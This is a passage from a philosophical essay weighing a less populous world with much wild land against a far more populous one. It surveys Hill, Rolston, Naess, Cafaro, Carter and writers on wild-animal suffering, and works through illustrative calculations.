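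Another reply accepts that something is wrong but finds the fault in the man's character. It builds on Hill (1983), *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, which describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree, then cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill asks what sort of person would do this, rather than what right he violated. Hill compares him with a grandson who inherits his grandmother's money after years of pretended devotion and then secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may harm nobody, but it reveals something ugly about the grandson. Hill thinks that indifference to nature often, though not always, goes with a lack of humility or gratitude.

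This reply may depend on the claim it was meant to avoid, that nature matters in itself. Spitting on the grave is ugly because the grandmother mattered, and if a forest did not matter, it is hard to see why destroying it would reveal more about a person than breaking stones does. Altshuler raises two other difficulties. Gratitude normally responds to someone's intentions, and nature has none. And if virtues are supposed to make a person's life go better, it is unclear how caring about distant rainforests helps a city dweller, who now has more to worry about.

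The two readings have different consequences for the choice between World W, which has 4 billion people and half its land wild, and World D, which has 40 billion people and little wild land. Parents in D who clear a forest to feed their children show no contempt for it, so the reading that blames the last man's character gives little reason to object to D. If the forest has value in itself, its loss counts against D whatever the parents' motives, but the example doesn't show how much. Nobody gains anything important from the killing the last man does, whereas D contains 36 billion more lives than W, so someone can condemn him and still choose D.

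Routley's variant is closer to D. In it, the last generation of people kills every wild animal, fishes out the seas, farms all the arable land intensively and replaces the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. D would look much like this, except that more generations would follow.

### Rolston and Naess

The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III held that people discover value in nature rather than create it. In Altshuler's summary, people contribute only their recognition of that value. Rolston valued a species as a line of life that may have lasted for millions of years, so extinction destroys more than the last few animals. In a 1996 essay, "Feeding People versus Saving Nature?", he argued that people should sometimes save nature even while others are hungry, especially when a species would otherwise be lost and hunger results from the way societies share land and food. Societies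 already pay for universities and concerts before everyone has enough to eat.

Rolston's case is easier to accept for W and D than for a hungry village today. Villagers near a reserve already exist and need food. The extra people in D will need food only if earlier generations choose to have them, so keeping the land wild would not starve anyone. Altshuler objects that value in nature does not by itself limit what people may do. Plague bacteria are products of evolution too, and nobody thinks doctors should spare them.

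In 1984, Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who introduced the term "deep ecology" in 1973, wrote an eight-point platform with the American philosopher George Sessions. They claimed that human life and cultures can flourish with a substantially smaller population, and that other life can flourish only if the human population falls. They also held that people may reduce the richness and diversity of life only to satisfy vital needs.

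The claim about people is probably true if the population falls to a few billion. The world had 3 billion people in 1960, and Eden and Kuruc estimate that halving the population would eventually leave each person about 17 per cent poorer, a loss that less than ten years of 2 per cent growth would make up. But the claim concerns only how well people live, so a supporter of the total view can agree with it and still count the missing lives as a loss. The claim about other life is more doubtful, since ten billion people who ate mainly plants could leave half the land wild.

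Critics of the platform have mostly attacked the phrase "vital needs", which may allow people to put human priorities first again. Lynch and Wells find it more chilling that, if the platform's demands are taken seriously, other life might sometimes outweigh what people need to survive. The choice between W and D does not involve that conflict. People in W have everything they need, and creating billions more people is not a vital need of anyone already alive. The platform would therefore rule out D even if the total view favoured it by a wide margin.

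### Cafaro on a fair share of the Earth

Philip Cafaro tries to state more exactly when a population has taken too much. Every species displaces others, and Cafaro does not object to people doing so on a modest scale. The injustice lies in one species taking so much habitat that a large share of the others disappears. Cafaro (2026), in *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, counts the world as overpopulated if:

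1. people are degrading essential ecosystem services worldwide in ways that could seriously harm present and future generations; or
2. people are displacing wild plants and animals so thoroughly that they threaten to cause a mass extinction; and
3. an unprecedentedly large population is part of the cause; and
4. a smaller population would make avoiding the damage significantly more likely.

Either of the first two conditions is enough if the last two also hold. Harm to other species can therefore make the world overpopulated even if no human is worse off. Cafaro also rejects a stricter fourth condition, which would require that a smaller population be the only way to avoid the damage. People would then have to try every technical remedy first, however risky.

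D meets the definition. If it keeps a tenth of its land wild, the species-area formula, with z at 0.25, gives a loss of 44 per cent of species, well above the 25 per cent that biologists sometimes use to define a mass extinction. The size of the population is part of the cause, and fewer people would make it easier to leave land wild. W keeps half its land wild and loses 16 per cent of species, so it does not meet the second condition, and nothing in its description suggests that it meets the first.

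But a very large population could also pass Cafaro's test. Forty billion people might do so if they grew their food under lamps and left a third of the planet wild, which is enough to keep species loss just under 25 per cent, provided their energy use did not overheat the planet. The test therefore depends on land use as well as population size.

Using the definition, Cafaro concludes that there are already too many people. Cafaro cites an estimate that present farming could feed only 3.4 billion people without exceeding four environmental limits. The same study found that thorough reform of farming could raise this to 10.2 billion, but Cafaro thinks it imprudent to rely on changes that people have never made on that scale. But this argument compares present farming with a future population. Without coercion, a fall to about 3 billion would take until the 2150s or later, and farming will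 change a great deal by then whether or not anyone plans it.

The fourth condition is also easy to meet. Having fewer people would make almost any damage that people cause easier to avoid, and so would eating less meat or using cleaner power. Cafaro accepts that all of these are worth pursuing, but argues that reducing population is the most promising because birth rates have fallen almost everywhere while consumption has risen. The evidence for the condition is stronger for extinction than for climate. Large predators have returned to parts of Europe where the rural population has shrunk, but on Budolfson and colleagues' figures, billions more people would barely change the amount of warming by 2200.

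The philosopher Bryan Norton has suggested that human-centred and nature-centred ethics usually recommend the same policies. Cafaro doubts that this holds for population, and comparing W and D shows why. If only average human welfare matters, W is already better and fair shares add nothing to the verdict. On the total view, fair shares reverse the verdict if sharing the Earth is a duty that no number of additional lives can override. If sharing is one consideration among several, it has to be weighed against the good of the additional lives, which Cafaro's definition leaves out.

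### Carter's pluralism

People who value other living things may still not prefer W. The British philosopher Robin Attfield holds that the good of every living thing has intrinsic value, but he gives precedence to complex capacities such as autonomy. Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*, argues that this view would favour as many people as possible at the lowest acceptable level of development, even at the expense of species that people can do without. Attfield (2005), in *Biocentric Consequentialism and Value-Pluralism*, replies that his theory supports a sustainable population that leaves room for most other species.

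Alan Carter instead accepts several values and trades them off. In *Moral theory and global population* (1999), Carter argues that neither total nor average happiness is enough by itself. The later paper adds the claims of animals, other living things and ecosystems. Carter represents the trade-offs with indifference curves, a tool from economics. Each curve joins outcomes that someone judges equally good, and the best choice is the feasible outcome on the highest curve.

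A simple version uses the invented curve from earlier, where welfare per person is 9 − √N − 4/N with N in billions. It assumes that every billion people take up 2.5 per cent of the land and the rest stays wild. The score in the last column is total welfare × welfare per person × the share of species kept.

| Population (billions) | Welfare per person | Total welfare (billions) | Land left wild | Species kept | Score |
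|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 24 | 90% | 97% | 140 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 50 | 78% | 94% | 261 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 76 | 60% | 88% | 318 |
| 25 | 3.8 | 96 | 38% | 78% | 288 |
| 36 | 2.9 | 104 | 10% | 56% | 169 |

Outcomes with the same score lie on the same indifference curve. With welfare per person unchanged, someone who used this score would accept a fall in the share of species kept from 88 to 64 per cent in return for a rise in total welfare from 76 to 104 billion. The score is highest at a population of about 17 billion, between the 4 billion that maximises average welfare and the 36 billion that maximises total welfare. Smaller populations score lower because fewer people enjoy good lives, and larger ones because average welfare and the number of species both fall.

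W scores slightly higher than D on the same measure, about 21,500 to 20,200, if a tenth of D's land is wild. Without the species term, D would lead by 36,000 to 25,600, and even a slightly lower weight on species would put D ahead.

The method doesn't supply those weights. Raising the species term to its fourth power, which makes it count for much more, lowers the best population from 17 billion to about 12 billion. Cubing welfare per person instead gives about 10 billion. Carter concludes that a pluralist approach clearly suggests a significant reduction in human numbers, but all three populations in this example are larger than today's. A reduction follows only if crowding harms people's lives or other species more than the example assumes, or if the weights are more extreme.

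One way to find the weights is to ask people to compare many cases and fit curves to their answers. But intuitions about billions of people are unreliable, as Huemer argues, and people disagree. Attfield also objects that pluralist theories either contradict themselves or turn into theories with a single value. This seems too strong, since someone choosing a job can weigh pay against free time without believing that they are really the same thing. But that person has only one set of preferences to satisfy, whereas people who must share a planet may have very different ones.

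### The welfare of wild animals

Each of these defences of wild land treats it as good for the life it contains. Some writers who care about individual animals doubt this. The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta, in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010), and the essayist Brian Tomasik, in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, give an argument along these lines:

1. The suffering of an animal that can feel matters, whether people or natural events cause it.
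2. Most species produce far more young than can survive. In a stable population, each parent has on average only one offspring that lives to breed.
3. Most animals therefore die young, often from hunger, cold, disease or predators.
4. A life that ends this way soon after it begins probably contains more suffering than enjoyment.
5. Most wild animals therefore probably have lives below the zero level.

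Suppose a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs, and two of them become breeding adults. Of the other 1,998, half die as eggs and feel nothing, and 999 die as tadpoles or young frogs. If each survivor's life is worth 100 units, the two total 200. The total for all the offspring is then negative if the average early death is worse than about −0.2 units.

Tomasik concludes that losing wild habitat generally reduces suffering, which would count in favour of D. If so, the last man, who kills painlessly, might even be improving the world. Horta instead favours looking for ways to help animals in the wild, such as vaccinating them.

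Step 4 is the weakest. Wild animals cannot rate their own lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and many young animals may die quickly or before they can feel anything. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model in 1995 in which evolution makes suffering exceed enjoyment. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff corrected an error in it, and the corrected model no longer supports that general conclusion. The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that wild animals may also enjoy much of ordinary life, such as feeding, exploring and resting, which observers notice less than a violent death.

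Rolston's reply, which does not depend on the sums, is that predation and early death are part of the process that produced the species he values, so a world without them would lack what makes nature valuable. People who care about each animal for its own sake will find this unsatisfying, because a starving fawn gains nothing from the process. Supporters of wild land who rely on compassion for animals therefore need a different argument from those who want species to survive.

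Counting the welfare of wild animals could greatly change the comparison. About ten quintillion (10¹⁹) mites, insects and other arthropods live on land, more than a billion for every person. Suppose that half of them lived in W's wild half, and that D had none in the cities and indoor farms that would take its place. D's lead over W on the total view is 880 billion units. If the average welfare of W's additional arthropods were about a six-millionth of a unit, they would cancel that lead. If it were that far below zero, the lead would double. Counting only animals more likely to feel, such as birds and mammals, would make the effect much smaller, but its direction would still be uncertain.

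D would also have farmed animals. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. At the same rate per person, D would slaughter nearly 400 billion a year and W about 40 billion, many of them after miserable lives. Growing plants under lamps or meat from cells would avoid this slaughter and suffering, while raising fish in tanks might add to it.

Until people know whether wild lives are good on balance, animal welfare gives no firm reason to choose either world. Keeping wild land would leave the choice open, but if Tomasik is right, many more animals would suffer in the meantime.
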